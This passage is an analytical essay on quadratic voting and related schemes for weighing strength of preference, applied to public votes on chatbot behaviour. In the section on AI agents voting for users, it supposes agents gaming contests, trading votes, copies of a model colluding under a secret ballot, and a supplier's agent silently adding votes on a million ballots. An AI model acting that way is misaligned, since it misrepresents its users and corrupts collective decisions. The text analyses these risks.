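The method needs neither money nor a common scale for people's feelings. But the designer has to know how often each person will feel strongly, and still has to compare people, because choosing the quotas and target means deciding how much weight one person's strong claim gets against another's. The decisions must also be independent, so that a strong feeling about one doesn't help predict feelings about the next.

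AI training involves as many decisions as the theorem requires. A developer could tell each labeler who compares a thousand pairs of answers to mark exactly 200 pairs "much better". That would stop an activist from giving every pair the strongest grade. But if the retired nurse compared only medical answers, she might feel strongly about 600 pairs, and for much the same reason each time. She would have to mark 400 of those as mild, while a labeler who hardly cared about any pair would still have to mark 200 "much better".

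## What happened when people voted with strength?

Researchers have tested quadratic voting and bonus votes with real people in surveys, mock referendums and exercises about AI behaviour. Nearly all of these trials used fixed budgets instead of money, so they can't show whether one person cares more than another.

### Surveys with a budget

In *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues asked registered American voters about ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers, a ban on abortion and equal pay for women. They randomly assigned each person to one of three surveys. In the first, 1,095 people rated each policy on a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". In the second, 1,048 people spread 100 credits over the ten policies, buying votes for or against each under the usual quadratic rule. In the third, 1,055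 people rated the policies and then voted on them with credits.

The ratings clustered towards the ends of the scale, especially on equal pay, where most people chose strong support. The votes were closer to a bell curve, with most people near the middle.

Part of this change comes from the limit on credits. Casting three votes on all ten policies uses 90 credits, and nobody has enough credits to cast four votes on more than six. Someone who feels as strongly as possible about all ten will therefore look moderate on each. This makes the bell curve weak evidence that Americans are less divided than their ratings suggest.

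The budget was more informative about individuals than the ratings were. One respondent gave strong ratings to every policy except sending troops to fight ISIS. With credits, the same person voted on only three: the minimum wage, taxes on corporations and the wealthy, and equal pay. Among people who took both surveys, 13.1% gave the strongest possible rating to at least eight policies, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight. A chatbot developer could use a budget to find out which of ten rules matters most to a user who calls them all essential.

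Quarfoot and colleagues also argue that the budget made people think harder. Voters took 132 seconds, compared with 102 for raters, and revised their answers five times on average instead of once. The revision counts exaggerate the difference, because the software counted a revision whenever a voter paused for two seconds and then changed the number of votes on the same policy. About 3.5 of the five revisions made a vote stronger. Some of these voters may have been reconsidering their priorities, but others were probably just using up their credits.

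### Do extra votes predict action?

If votes measure strength of feeling, people who cast more of them should be more willing to act. At the end of the survey, Quarfoot and colleagues asked people which issues they wanted more information about so that they might take action. Strong supporters asked for it 42.3% of the time under the rating scale and 42.8% of the time under quadratic voting, where a strong supporter was someone who cast three or more votes. The two methods were therefore about equally good at separating strong supporters from everyone else. Quadratic voting also showed differences among strong supporters, since those who cast more than three votes were more likely to ask for information than those who cast exactly three.

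A rating scale with more points might have done the same. The experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues comes closer to a fair test, because one of its three groups both rated each policy and answered the importance question. Multiplying the two answers gives a scale with 23 levels, about as many as the quadratic ballot offers.

The first round, in October 2018, had 3,551 participants. The researchers told them that forty people would win \$100 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a group campaigning on either side of gun control or immigration. Rules on research funds later prevented the donations, so the winners kept the full \$100, but nobody knew this when they chose. About four months later, 1,569 of the participants returned and could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

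The predicted difference in donations between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters of gun control was about \$20 larger when the researchers used votes than when they used plain ratings, and about \$13 larger than when they used ratings with the importance question. For immigration, votes also predicted donations better than plain ratings did, but their advantage over the importance question was only about \$5 and could easily be due to chance. Votes predicted letters about abortion better than ratings did, but not letters about the minimum wage. Across all the tasks in the second round, the advantage of votes over the importance question was not statistically significant.

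These comparisons may make the quadratic ballot look better than it is. Suppose supporters of gun control give \$20 to one side and opponents give \$20 to the other. If they all choose the ends of a rating scale, moving from one end to the other predicts a \$40 difference in donations. If the same people use only the middle half of the voting scale, moving from end to end predicts an \$80 difference, even though the votes contain no new information about anyone. Cavaillé and her co-authors acknowledge that the noise in the votes grew along with the signal, so the ratio between them stayed roughly stable.

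The results on equal pay are harder to explain this way. Nearly everyone strongly supported it on the rating scale, so people who would benefit gave much the same ratings as people who merely approved. Under quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes people cast in favour. When the importance question was added to the rating scale, there were more women at the very top of the scale, but no steady rise.

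A quadratic ballot therefore seems to measure strength somewhat better than an importance question on subjects where party loyalty or general approval leads everyone to answer at the same end of the scale. On less politicised subjects, Cavaillé and her co-authors think the importance question may be enough. It takes about as long to answer as the quadratic ballot but doesn't need the ballot's 90-second instruction video. They also lost less data with it, 4% compared with 10%.

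This experiment doesn't show whether the quadratic price matters or whether any limited budget would work. Cavaillé and her co-authors suggest comparing quadratic pricing with a budget in which every vote costs the same. Quarfoot and colleagues cite earlier work in which budgets of that kind led people to concentrate their votes on one or two issues, as the theory predicts.

### Do the winners change?

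A better measure of strength is useful for making decisions only if it sometimes improves them. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested this with four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. They concerned bilingual teaching, reporting undocumented immigrants to federal authorities, teacher tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects.

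The researchers recruited 647 Californians online in May 2016. Each person said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions according to importance. About half then received one bonus vote, as in the referendum scheme described earlier, and 306 of their ballots were usable. The rest (313 usable ballots) chose one of four simplified quadratic ballots:

| Ballot | Number of propositions voted on | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
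|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Voters who concentrate their votes have less total weight, as they do under quadratic voting. To give people a reason to take the vote seriously, the researchers promised that for each proposition that passed, they would give \$250 to an organisation supporting it.

Neither system changed any result. The immigration measure came closest. In the quadratic group, it lost by 136 people to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 once the votes were weighted, so one more red ballot in favour would have passed it.

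One real vote for each system gives little evidence of how often results would change. Casella and Sanchez therefore simulated 10,000 electorates for each system by picking people at random from the original participants, allowing repeats. They counted how often the smaller side won at least one proposition and checked whether total welfare rose.

Their welfare score is 0% for tossing a coin on each proposition and 100% for always picking the side with more points. In the example of the hundred chatbot users, total welfare is 60 if A wins, 120 if B wins, and 90 on average with a coin toss. Majority rule picks A and would score

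$$\frac{60 - 90}{120 - 90} = -100\%.$$

Majority rule did much better in California. The table gives averages over several assumptions about how people use their votes. The last two columns pool both groups of participants and leave out the assumption that people vote exactly as they did in the survey, because nobody tried both systems.

| | Bonus vote, own group | Quadratic, own group | Bonus vote, pooled | Quadratic, pooled |
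|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electorates where a minority won something | 35% | 30% | 18% | 34% |
| Welfare score under majority rule | 71% | 94% | 89% | 89% |
| Welfare score under the new system | 85% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Share of electorates with a minority win where welfare fell | 11% | 31% | 14% | 13% |

The bonus vote and quadratic voting both produced higher average welfare than majority rule, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When both systems faced the same population, minorities won more often under quadratic voting. When the simulation used people's actual choices, welfare fell in 28% of the electorates where the bonus vote produced a minority win, and in 36% of those where quadratic voting did.

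Harmful wins are more likely when majority rule already works well, because it leaves few mistakes to correct. That explains much of the gap between 31% and 13% for quadratic voting in the table. If a developer's users mostly agree, or if both sides of a disagreement feel about equally strongly, letting strong feelings change the result may do more harm than good.

The welfare scores rely on the 100 points, which people assigned a few minutes before voting and had no financial reason to assign carefully. Everyone had the same number of points, so the results show that these systems respond to people's stated priorities, but don't show that the systems would raise total welfare when some people care more than others.

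### Did voters understand what their votes cost?

People used the simple bonus vote fairly sensibly. About 74% gave it to the proposition to which they had assigned the most points. In an earlier version of the study, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting* (2019), Casella and Sanchez estimated that about a quarter of people chose more or less at random.

The bonus vote still failed to correct the immigration result. In the group that used it, supporters of the measure had assigned more points in total, but opponents cast most of the bonus votes. Opponents who used their bonus vote on the measure had given the issue 43.7 points on average, compared with 55.9 for supporters who did the same. Each bonus vote counted equally, so the supporters' stronger feelings carried no extra weight. Casella and Sanchez say that this difference in behaviour involved few people and may be noise.

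People had more trouble with quadratic ballots. In theory, 24% of them should have chosen the red ballot, given the points they had assigned, but 40% did. Choosing it meant giving up half of their total weight and any say on the other three propositions. Casella and Sanchez found that adding an ordinary vote on every proposition reduced the number of harmful minority wins without much effect on average welfare. This change makes quadratic voting more like the bonus-vote system, and the researchers question whether its remaining advantage justifies the extra complexity.

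The voters who chose red may have understood what they were giving up, and simply enjoyed casting the heaviest vote available or wanted to make a point about one issue. Either way, the number of votes no longer matches the strength of the preference.

The survey by Quarfoot and colleagues revealed a different problem, in how people use spare credits. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a policy. Raising a vote from three to four takes 7 credits, so a person with 3 credits left can't strengthen any vote of three or more, but she can cast one vote on each of three issues she had planned to skip. Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that people did this, either because they had a slight opinion or because they liked to finish with nothing left. A single vote may therefore mean no opinion. Letting people save unused credits for later would reduce this problem.

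In that survey, 65% of the people assigned to quadratic voting completed the ballot, compared with 68% of those assigned to ratings. The quadratic voting group scored the experience 7.9 out of 10 on average, and the ratings group scored it 8.5. Some quadratic voters complained that they couldn't say how they really felt because each extra vote on an issue used more of their budget than the last, which suggests that they understood the budget but disliked it.

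### Quadratic voting in politics

Some organisations have used quadratic voting for real decisions. In April 2019, the Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used it to choose their priorities from 107 possible bills. Each lawmaker had 100 tokens, enough for ten votes on one bill. The Equal Pay for Equal Work Act came first with 60 votes.

No lawmaker spent all 100 tokens on a single bill, so nobody gave the Act more than nine of its 60 votes, and at least seven people supported it. The totals also separated the favourites from the rest, which is useful to a group with far more bills than it has time to pass. It is unclear from the totals whether a show of hands would have produced the same list. Lawmakers who expected the Act to win also had a reason to spend their tokens on other bills, so its total could understate the support for it.

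Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon gave each judge 99 points. Ten votes for one project required 100, so that a judge who gave a project the maximum of nine votes, using 81 points, would still have 18 for others. In Germany, the party Volt used quadratic voting at a congress to rank the topics in its manifesto. These uses show that organisers can run such a vote, but nobody can tell how well it measured people's priorities without an independent record of what they cared about.

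### Voting on how a chatbot should behave

Inclusive.AI, a project with funding from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, has tried quadratic voting on questions about AI. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its experiments, in which 114 Americans saw how GPT-4 had interpreted a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed the interpretation with an AI system and with each other, then had 48 hours to vote on four ways to handle such videos in future.

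The researchers randomly varied the voting method and the distribution of tokens. Some participants used quadratic voting, and others used "weighted" voting, in which each token counted as one vote. Participants either had equal numbers of tokens or belonged to a group in which 20% of the people held 80% of the tokens, to imitate the influence of early adopters.

In the unequal groups, each privileged voter had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. Quadratic voting reduces the effect of this inequality but doesn't remove it. Suppose that a group has six privileged voters and twenty-four others, and that each person puts all their tokens on one option. With weighted voting, the six have 80% of the votes. With quadratic voting, they have half, because each privileged voter has only four times as many votes as an ordinary voter (the square root of 16 is 4).

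The table shows the average share of tokens that participants gave to each option.

| | Quadratic, equal tokens | Quadratic, unequal tokens | Weighted, equal tokens | Weighted, unequal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give more specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Analyse speakers' emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| Add a user feedback loop | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |

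Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes. The table doesn't support this for the choice itself, because the options rank in the same order in all four groups. With about thirty people in each group, the largest difference in any row, 43% versus 33%, could easily be due to chance. The averages also count every participant equally, however many tokens they held, so they don't show the final tally in the groups with unequal tokens.

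The method had more effect on how people felt about the process. Participants worried less about unexpected outcomes under quadratic voting, particularly with equal tokens. Equal tokens also made the process seem more politically equal. Satisfaction was high in every condition (3.89 to 4.17 out of 5) and highest under quadratic voting with *unequal* tokens. One participant liked "the square thing" because it reduced the advantage of people with more tokens, which suggests that at least some voters understood the rule.

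A larger experiment from the project involved 177 people from around the world, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* describes its participants as people with visual impairments and people from the global south, groups that AI developers seldom consult. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that records its votes on a blockchain.) The researchers again compared four voting arrangements, this time by measuring how democratic participants thought the process was.

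These perceptions matter to a developer because the public may accept a decision more readily if it trusts the process. But people can find a vote fair even when it measures their preferences badly. Neither experiment compared participants' votes with a separate measure of how much they cared, as Casella and Sanchez did, or with their later behavior, as Cavaillé and her co-authors did.

Voting on every question about a chatbot would take the public a great deal of time, and language models could in principle fill in some of the ballots. *Generative AI voting* tests this with data from three US presidential elections and a 2023 vote on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau. The researchers gave language models personal information about real voters and had the models vote in their place. The Aarau ballots are the most relevant here because voters could show some strength of preference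 by spreading points over projects, though not under quadratic voting rules.

The study's title states that "fair collective choice is resilient to LLM biases and inconsistencies". A group result can hold up despite many individual mistakes if those mistakes push it in different directions. That would be less reassuring for a minority that feels strongly. A model that knows the retired nurse's age and job might guess that she favours the warning about eating disorders, but it would have much less information for guessing whether she would spend 4 credits on it or 64.

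### Has anyone tested exaggeration?

None of these trials was designed to measure how much people exaggerate when they have something to gain. Votes in the two surveys couldn't change any policy, and some participants in Inclusive.AI doubted that developers would act on the result. The Colorado lawmakers were making a real decision, but their votes are the only evidence of what they wanted.

Casella and Sanchez offered a small real stake, the \$250 for an organisation, and looked for one kind of strategic voting. People who wanted to influence results could have used their bonus vote on the immigration measure, which was the closest contest, instead of on the issue they cared about most. The researchers estimated that only 4% of people did this, with a plausible range from 0% to 14%. But participants had seen no polls of the other voters and may not have known that the contest was close,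 which campaigners in a real referendum would have told them.

In laboratory experiments with storable votes, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that people cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them, but not the exact numbers the theory recommends (*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*). The outcomes were still almost as efficient as the theory predicts. This suggests that storable votes can tolerate honest mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that they can withstand a determined campaign, in which people can talk to each other and agree on how to vote.

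A chatbot developer could test whether users exaggerate how strongly they feel. It could ask two random groups of users the same questions, truthfully telling one group that their answers will decide how the model behaves and the other that the answers are only for research. If the first group reported much stronger preferences, exaggeration would be a likely explanation, although some people might think harder when the result matters. Repeating the test with ratings, an importance question and a quadratic ballot would show which method's results change least when people have a reason to exaggerate.

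## How can groups, fake identities and AI agents game the weights?

Under quadratic voting, one person pays 100 credits for ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each pay only 10 credits between them. In general, $V$ votes spread evenly over $k$ accounts cost

$$k\left(\frac{V}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{V^2}{k}.$$

Claiming a strong preference is expensive only if each account belongs to a different person who decides independently. Someone with a hundred accounts can buy the same votes for a hundredth of the price.

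Fake accounts also help under one person, one vote. The table compares how many votes their owner gets. With money, she has \$100 to spend across all her accounts, while with credits, each new account comes with its own 100.

| Accounts | One person, one vote | Quadratic voting, \$100 in total | Quadratic voting, 100 credits per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 250 |
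| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

A hundred accounts multiply a person's votes by 100 under ordinary voting but only by 10 under quadratic voting with money, which makes the latter more resistant by this measure. However, it gives refunds to every account, including those that buy no votes. In the earlier example, the hundred chatbot users paid \$105 in total and each got \$1.05 back. Ten idle fake accounts would have earned their owner about \$9.55.

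If each account gets voting credits, someone with a hundred accounts multiplies her votes by 100, as she would under ordinary voting, but she can also spend all their credits on one issue. A real user who cares equally about sixteen issues casts 2.5 votes on each. A fake account can cast ten votes on a single issue, which gives it as much weight there as four such users. One person, one vote prevents this because nobody can move an unused vote to another issue.

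A fixed price per vote would remove the saving from splitting votes across accounts, but it would also let the person with the most intense preference dictate the result, as the earlier comparison of prices showed. Charging more for each extra vote limits that person's influence but rewards splitting. Changing the price therefore can't solve the problem, so the organisers have to know which accounts belong together.

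### Trading votes

Real people can get the same saving by cooperating. A post on the forum LessWrong, *quadratic voting and collusion*, gives the example of two friends with \$100 each, one of whom cares only about cause A and the other only about cause B. Acting alone, each buys ten votes for their own cause. If each instead spends \$50 on each cause, A and B get about 14.1 votes each. With 25 such people and 25 causes, every cause would get 50 votes.

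One commenter objects that this is just political organising, citing the Teamsters union's support for the civil rights movement. People in a coalition often come to care about each other's causes, and then the extra votes reflect real preferences. The post's author replies that quadratic voting is meant to find out how much people care, and that it can't do this if they spread votes around to avoid the quadratic rule. The two friends still don't care about each other's causes, so 14.1 votes overstate how much anyone cares about either. A group with stronger preferences but no trading partners could lose to them.

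The usual remedy is a very strict secret ballot. Another commenter quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, as writing that voters must be unable to prove to anyone how they voted. Otherwise people can sell their votes, and the system becomes one dollar, one vote. A rich person acting alone would pay \$1 million for a thousand votes, but could instead pay a thousand strangers \$2 each to cast one vote.

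Under perfect secrecy, each friend has a reason to cheat. If the first spends all \$100 on A while the second keeps to the deal, A gets 17.1 votes instead of 14.1. But the post's author points out that many people keep promises nobody can check. The author also thinks that agents able to predict each other could cooperate without proof afterwards. The post mentions FairBot, a theoretical program that cooperates with another program if it can prove the other will cooperate too. Such cooperation is far-fetched for human voters but less so for software agents that can read each other's code.

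### How large does a conspiracy have to be?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that quadratic voting gives too much power to people who are good at coordinating. In an ordinary election, a group that votes as a bloc has more reason to turn out and inform itself, but this advantage stops growing once everyone votes and knows what they want. Under quadratic voting, the group also has a reason to buy more votes, and that reason gets stronger as the group grows. Hanson later corrected his argument, adding that groups in ordinary elections can also keep gaining as they grow, by trading votes internally. A reader argued that the incentive to collude is greatest under ordinary voting, because voters there can't buy a second vote at any price.

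Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, calculates how much a group gains by acting together. A person acting alone ignores the benefit her votes bring to others on her side. A group of $M$ people acting together takes that benefit into account, so it buys $M$ times as many votes for the same total intensity.

In the earlier example with money, A's sixty supporters bought half a vote each and lost by 60 to 30. If ten of them act together, each buys five votes. Their fifty votes, plus 25 from A's other supporters, beat B's 60. Just over 3.5 votes each would be enough, at about \$12.25 per person. One supporter acting alone would have to spend over \$930 to get the same result.

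But each of the ten has a reason to drop out. If one of them goes back to half a vote, she saves \$24.75 and gives up 4.5 votes worth \$1 each to her, so she gains \$20.25. This is the square of 4.5, and Weyl shows that the gain from dropping out always grows with the square of the extra votes when the two sides are evenly balanced. He thinks this temptation would probably stop collusion from doing much harm in a large, balanced electorate.

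Conspiracies are more stable when one side expects to win easily. A few extreme opponents can then buy enough votes to overturn the result. Once one of them has bought half the votes the group needs, a partner gets good value by buying the other half.

Weyl uses California's 2008 vote on same-sex marriage to estimate how many conspirators this would take, assuming that preferences become rarer only gradually as they get more extreme. If nobody suspects a conspiracy, three to seven people might be enough. That is hardly better than the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which two people can defeat. If each conspirator must also have a selfish reason to stick to the plan, the conspiracy needs nearly a hundred people, and the authorities would be more likely to catch them.

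The most important protection against a conspiracy is that people who expect one think the result might be close and buy more votes, which the conspirators then have to match. A hundred conspirators would raise the inefficiency from 0.058% to about 0.5%, where 0% means the electorate always chooses the better option and 100% means it always chooses the worse one. Weyl thinks it would take roughly a thousand conspirators to do significant damage. He reached these results by approximation and did not prove them, but he is at least 90% confident in them.

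The protection is weaker with voice credits, because people who have already spent their whole budget can respond to a conspiracy only by taking credits from other issues. A developer who uses credits to stop rich users from buying more influence therefore gives up part of the defence that Weyl relies on.

### Choosing the questions

Hanson also mentions that quadratic voting could make it matter more who sets the agenda. When voters divide one budget of credits among all the questions, whoever writes the questions can affect the answers.

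In one case of the earlier vote on the warning and on jokes, the forty cared little about jokes and won on the warning by 379 to 268.

An organiser who wants the warning gone could split the question into four: whether to delete it, hide it behind a link, cut it to three words, or show it only on request. If any one of these changes would make the warning useless, the forty have to defeat all four. If each of them still spends 90 credits on the subject, that is 22.5 credits, or 4.7 votes, per question. Together the forty have about 190 votes on each. If each of the sixty still spends 20 credits, all on deletion, they win that question by 268 to 190. But they have to agree on a target, because if they spread their credits evenly, they have only 134 votes on each question and lose all four.

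Bundling can have the same effect. Suppose the sixty want jokes and the forty don't. When the questions are separate, the forty keep the warning and the sixty get their jokes. If the organiser offers only "jokes and no warning" or "a warning and no jokes", everyone spends 100 credits on that one choice, and the sixty get both things they want by 600 votes to 400.

The organiser could also add a decoy, such as a proposal to stop the chatbot from discussing health at all. Suppose the sixty ignore it, while the forty care about it twice as much as about the warning and think it might pass. The forty would move credits to the decoy, their votes for the warning would drop from 379 to 177, and they would lose. Published polls would help by showing that the decoy has no chance, although polls can also make credit votes less informative, as described earlier.

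Bundling also works under ordinary majority rule. Splitting and decoys are especially dangerous when each voter divides one budget among several questions, because using more of it to defend one position leaves less for the others. A developer could fix the list of questions in advance and ask an independent reviewer to look for duplicates. This would limit the problem, but whoever decides which questions are duplicates would have some control over the result.

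### Fake donors and discounts for agreement

Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, has used a related rule called *quadratic funding* to divide matching funds among projects. If donors give a project the amounts $c_1, c_2, \ldots$, the formula sets its total funding at

$$\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2 = \sum_i c_i + 2\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{c_i c_j}.$$

A single \$100 donation gets a project \$100 in total, but a hundred \$1 donations get it \$10,000, or less if the matching fund is too small. This rewards broad support, but it also rewards a project owner who donates \$100 to her own project through a hundred fake donors and collects the match. Fake donors can bring in cash directly, while a fake vote helps someone only if it changes a decision.

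Gitcoin has responded with identity checks and with formulas that reduce the match for donors who behave alike. On the right-hand side of the equation, the first sum is the money that donors gave, and the second is the subsidy. The subsidy has one term for each pair of donors, so the platform can shrink a pair's term if the two often support the same projects. A hundred donors who give \$1 each make 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds \$2, for a total subsidy of \$9,900. A 90% discount would cut this to \$990.

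A voting system could use the same idea by treating accounts that always vote alike as one person with a larger budget. Ten accounts with 1,000 credits between them would then cast 31.6 votes instead of 100.

But honest people also agree with one another. If the system treated the sixty and the forty as two clusters, their totals would be 77 and 63 instead of 600 and 400. Members of a patients' group who all want the warning for the same good reason would lose most of their influence. A careful cheat, however, could disguise her accounts and lose little influence, because the last vote always takes the most credits. If each account spends 19 credits on random other issues, it has 81 left, enough for nine votes instead of ten.

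This also makes it hard to judge how well such defences work. If a platform catches fewer fake accounts than a year ago, there may be fewer to catch, or they may be better disguised.

### Checking that each account is a person

Weyl also considered fraud by one person using many identities. He estimated that in an electorate the size of California's, one or two dozen identities could do real harm if nobody expected the fraud. If everyone knew about it, the fraudster would need hundreds of thousands of identities, and Weyl thought the authorities would certainly notice fraud on that scale.

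That was in 2015, and AI has since made it much easier to run many convincing fake identities. According to *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, coordinating a fake crowd now costs pennies. Voinea (2026) argues in *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy* that AI-powered avatars can fabricate "synthetic majorities". An online vote on chatbot behaviour would be an easy target, since opening an account often takes little more than an email address.

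*Proof of personhood* is any method of showing that an account belongs to a human who has no other account. An organiser might ask for a government document, scan people's eyes, or have existing members vouch for new ones. No check is perfect, so it is useful to judge a check by how much it adds to the price of a fake account.

Suppose the hundred users vote only on the warning, with 100 credits each, and A leads by 600 to 400. A supporter of B who values winning at \$300 needs 21 fake accounts to win. At 10 cents each, they cost \$2.10. At \$20 each, they cost \$420, more than she would gain. But two supporters could split that cost and both gain, so identity checks have to be strong enough to deter groups as well as individuals.

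The easiest way to make fake identities more expensive is to charge everyone for an identity. Downes (2026) points out that the designers of blockchains faced the same problem and required an expensive "proof of work" to deter fake participants. He doesn't think this would suit a democracy, especially one with trillionaires, and suggests a "proof of life" instead. Voinea's criteria for online political debate lead to a similar objection. They include insulation from economic domination as well as authenticity and a verifiable origin, and a fee would let rich people buy identities while discouraging poor people from having even one.

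Documents and scans have other drawbacks. The nineteen-year-old with early signs of an eating disorder may not want a company to have a way to link her passport to her conversations about food. Cryptography can let people prove they are on a list of verified voters without revealing which entry is theirs, but someone still has to compile the list, and people without documents may not get onto it.

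Even a perfect list wouldn't stop verified people from renting out their accounts or protect voters from persuasion. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that advances in AI could make it possible to manipulate beliefs and behaviour across whole populations. If a swarm of bots convinces real users that the warning is a form of censorship, the votes those users cast will all pass the identity check.

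### Letting an AI agent vote

A personal AI agent could infer what its user wants from past conversations and fill in the ballot for her. If it did so faithfully, it might record her priorities better than she would at the end of a long questionnaire.

An agent that tries to get its user as much as possible would work out how close each contest is and move her credits accordingly, rather than simply report her priorities. Few people in Casella and Sanchez's California study seem to have done this with their bonus vote. An agent could do it for every question, repeat it after each new poll, and look for other agents willing to trade votes. Two copies of the same model might also predict each other well enough to keep such a bargain under a secret ballot.

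Quadratic voting may therefore work partly because people are bad at exploiting it. If AI agents made everyone good at exploiting it at the same time, the vote totals would reflect less accurately what people care about. If only some users had a skilled agent, those users would gain and the others would lose.

The company that supplies the agents would have a different kind of power. Suppose a million people use the same agent, and it spends one credit of each user's budget on a question they have no opinion about. The other votes on each ballot shrink by only about 0.5%, which nobody would notice. The agent has added a million votes to one side, as many as 100,000 people could cast by spending their whole budgets.

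AI agents that vote for their users could distort the result without any bad intent. If the model behind the agents slightly overestimates how many people dislike warnings, it will make the same small mistake on a million ballots. Users who check their own ballots will see a single vote that looks harmless. To find the error, someone would have to compare the agents' votes with what a random sample of their users say they want. The agents should probably leave a question blank when they have little evidence of a user's opinion.

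### Minds that can be copied

An AI system might one day have its own vote. Harsimony (2026), in *Personhood for digital minds is good*, argues for giving digital minds legal liability and the right to take part in markets, while leaving voting rights for later. This would put them in a similar position to corporations today. Even without a vote, a digital mind that can earn money could try to buy votes from people.

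If digital minds got votes, proof of personhood would no longer settle how many votes each mind should have. A copy of a mind might have its own preferences and well-being, so it isn't necessarily a fake. The blog post *Democracy with Cheaply Creatable Minds* connects its proposal to convex analysis, the branch of mathematics that covers curves such as the quadratic price. Its author used GPT-6 to help with the algebra.

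Copying is difficult to control when the credits needed rise with the square of the votes cast. If every copy gets 100 credits, 10,000 copies can cast 100,000 votes. Making them share the original's 100 credits reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Each copy then has 0.01 credits, enough for a tenth of a vote if the system allows fractions, so together they can cast 1,000 votes, a hundred times as many as the original could alone. To remove the advantage, the organisers have to add up the copies' votes on an issue and deduct the square of the total from the shared credits. The copies can then cast only ten votes on an issue between them, however many copies there are.

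This rule removes the incentive to make copies to win votes, but it treats all the copies as one person forever. Two copies that spend twenty years doing different work may end up disagreeing about almost everything. If each has as much at stake as a human voter, the arguments from welfare and equality both support counting them separately. But if every new mind gets a full set of votes, whoever can pay for the most computing power can win any vote by creating enough minds that agree with them. Parents can't do this with children, who take about eighteen years to become voters and may not vote the way their parents hoped.

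A possible compromise is to start copies of an AI agent on a shared budget and give them more independent votes as their views diverge. The test would need to measure divergence on the questions that matter. Otherwise an owner could train a thousand copies to disagree about trivial topics, such as music, but vote together on the warning.

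## Would weighting by conviction hand control to fanatics?

A *fanatic* here is a person who puts nearly all their weight on one outcome and accepts almost no trade against it. A fanatic in this sense can be right. People who fear that weighting by conviction would empower fanatics may have different problems in mind. One person might truly care more than everyone else combined, a small group might put all its influence into a single issue, or the rule might give moderate people a reason to become extreme. A safeguard against one of these problems can make another worse.

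### One person who outweighs everyone

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described the *utility monster*, a creature that gains far more from any sacrifice other people make than they lose. A rule that maximises total welfare therefore seems to require everyone else to give up everything for it, which Nozick found unacceptable.

Suppose one of A's sixty supporters among the chatbot users has a true strength of 100 instead of 1. A now has the higher total, by 159 to 120, and one woman has changed the answer that everybody gets. Protection against exaggeration doesn't help, because she isn't exaggerating and A really is the welfare optimum.

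A utilitarian can accept this result. If the warning bothers her a hundred times as much as it bothers her neighbour, ignoring that seems callous. Nozick's example is harder to accept because the others lose so much. His alternative is a *side constraint*, a limit on what anyone may do to a person, however much other people would gain. He allowed that such limits might give way when breaking one would save people from excruciating suffering. But a side constraint doesn't help much in choosing between A and B, since neither answer sacrifices anybody. It would matter if the woman wanted the chatbot to publish other users' private conversations.

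Equal voice credits fully solve the problem of the utility monster. With 100 credits, she can cast ten votes on one issue, whether the strength of her preference is 10 or 10 million. But equal credits also give a lot of power to people who care about only one issue.

### A group that cares about one issue

Suppose the developer puts 25 questions to a vote and gives each user 100 credits to cover all of them, as in the version of quadratic voting that Hanson calls "voting quarks" in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*. A fanatic spends all 100 credits on one question and casts ten votes. Everyone else spreads their credits evenly, spends four on each question, and casts two votes. If fanatics make up a share $f$ of the users and everyone else opposes them, they win their issue when

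$$10f > 2(1-f), \quad \text{or} \quad f > \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The result depends heavily on the price of votes. The last column of the table covers the more common case in which the other users disagree with each other. It gives, in round numbers, the most one-sided split among them that fanatics making up 2% of users could reverse.

| Rule | Votes per fanatic | Votes per other user | Share of fanatics needed against everyone else | Split that 2% can reverse |
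|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 1 | 1 | 50% | 51 to 49 |
| Quadratic price | 10 | 2 | 16.7% | 55 to 45 |
| Linear price (one credit per vote) | 100 | 4 | 3.8% | 75 to 25 |

The quadratic rule is a large improvement on the linear one, but it still lets 17% of users defeat the other 83%. The threshold falls as the number of questions rises. With $n$ questions it is $1/(1+\sqrt{n})$, so on a ballot of 400 questions just under 5% of users would be enough.

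Each extra vote on a question uses more of a user's budget than the last. This is supposed to discourage fanatics from spending everything on one question, but it works only if they have another use for the budget. An ordinary user who spent everything on one question would lose her say on 24 others that matter to her just as much. A fanatic loses nothing by doing the same, because she doesn't care about the other 24. If she had to buy votes with money, she would at least have to give up something else she could buy.

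Casting ten votes on one question doesn't prove that someone is a fanatic. A user who finds the other 24 questions boring and has only a slight opinion about this one will cast the same ballot, because credits don't show who cares more overall. A win for the ten-vote users raises total welfare if they care five times as much about the question as each of the others does, but it may lower welfare if they barely care.

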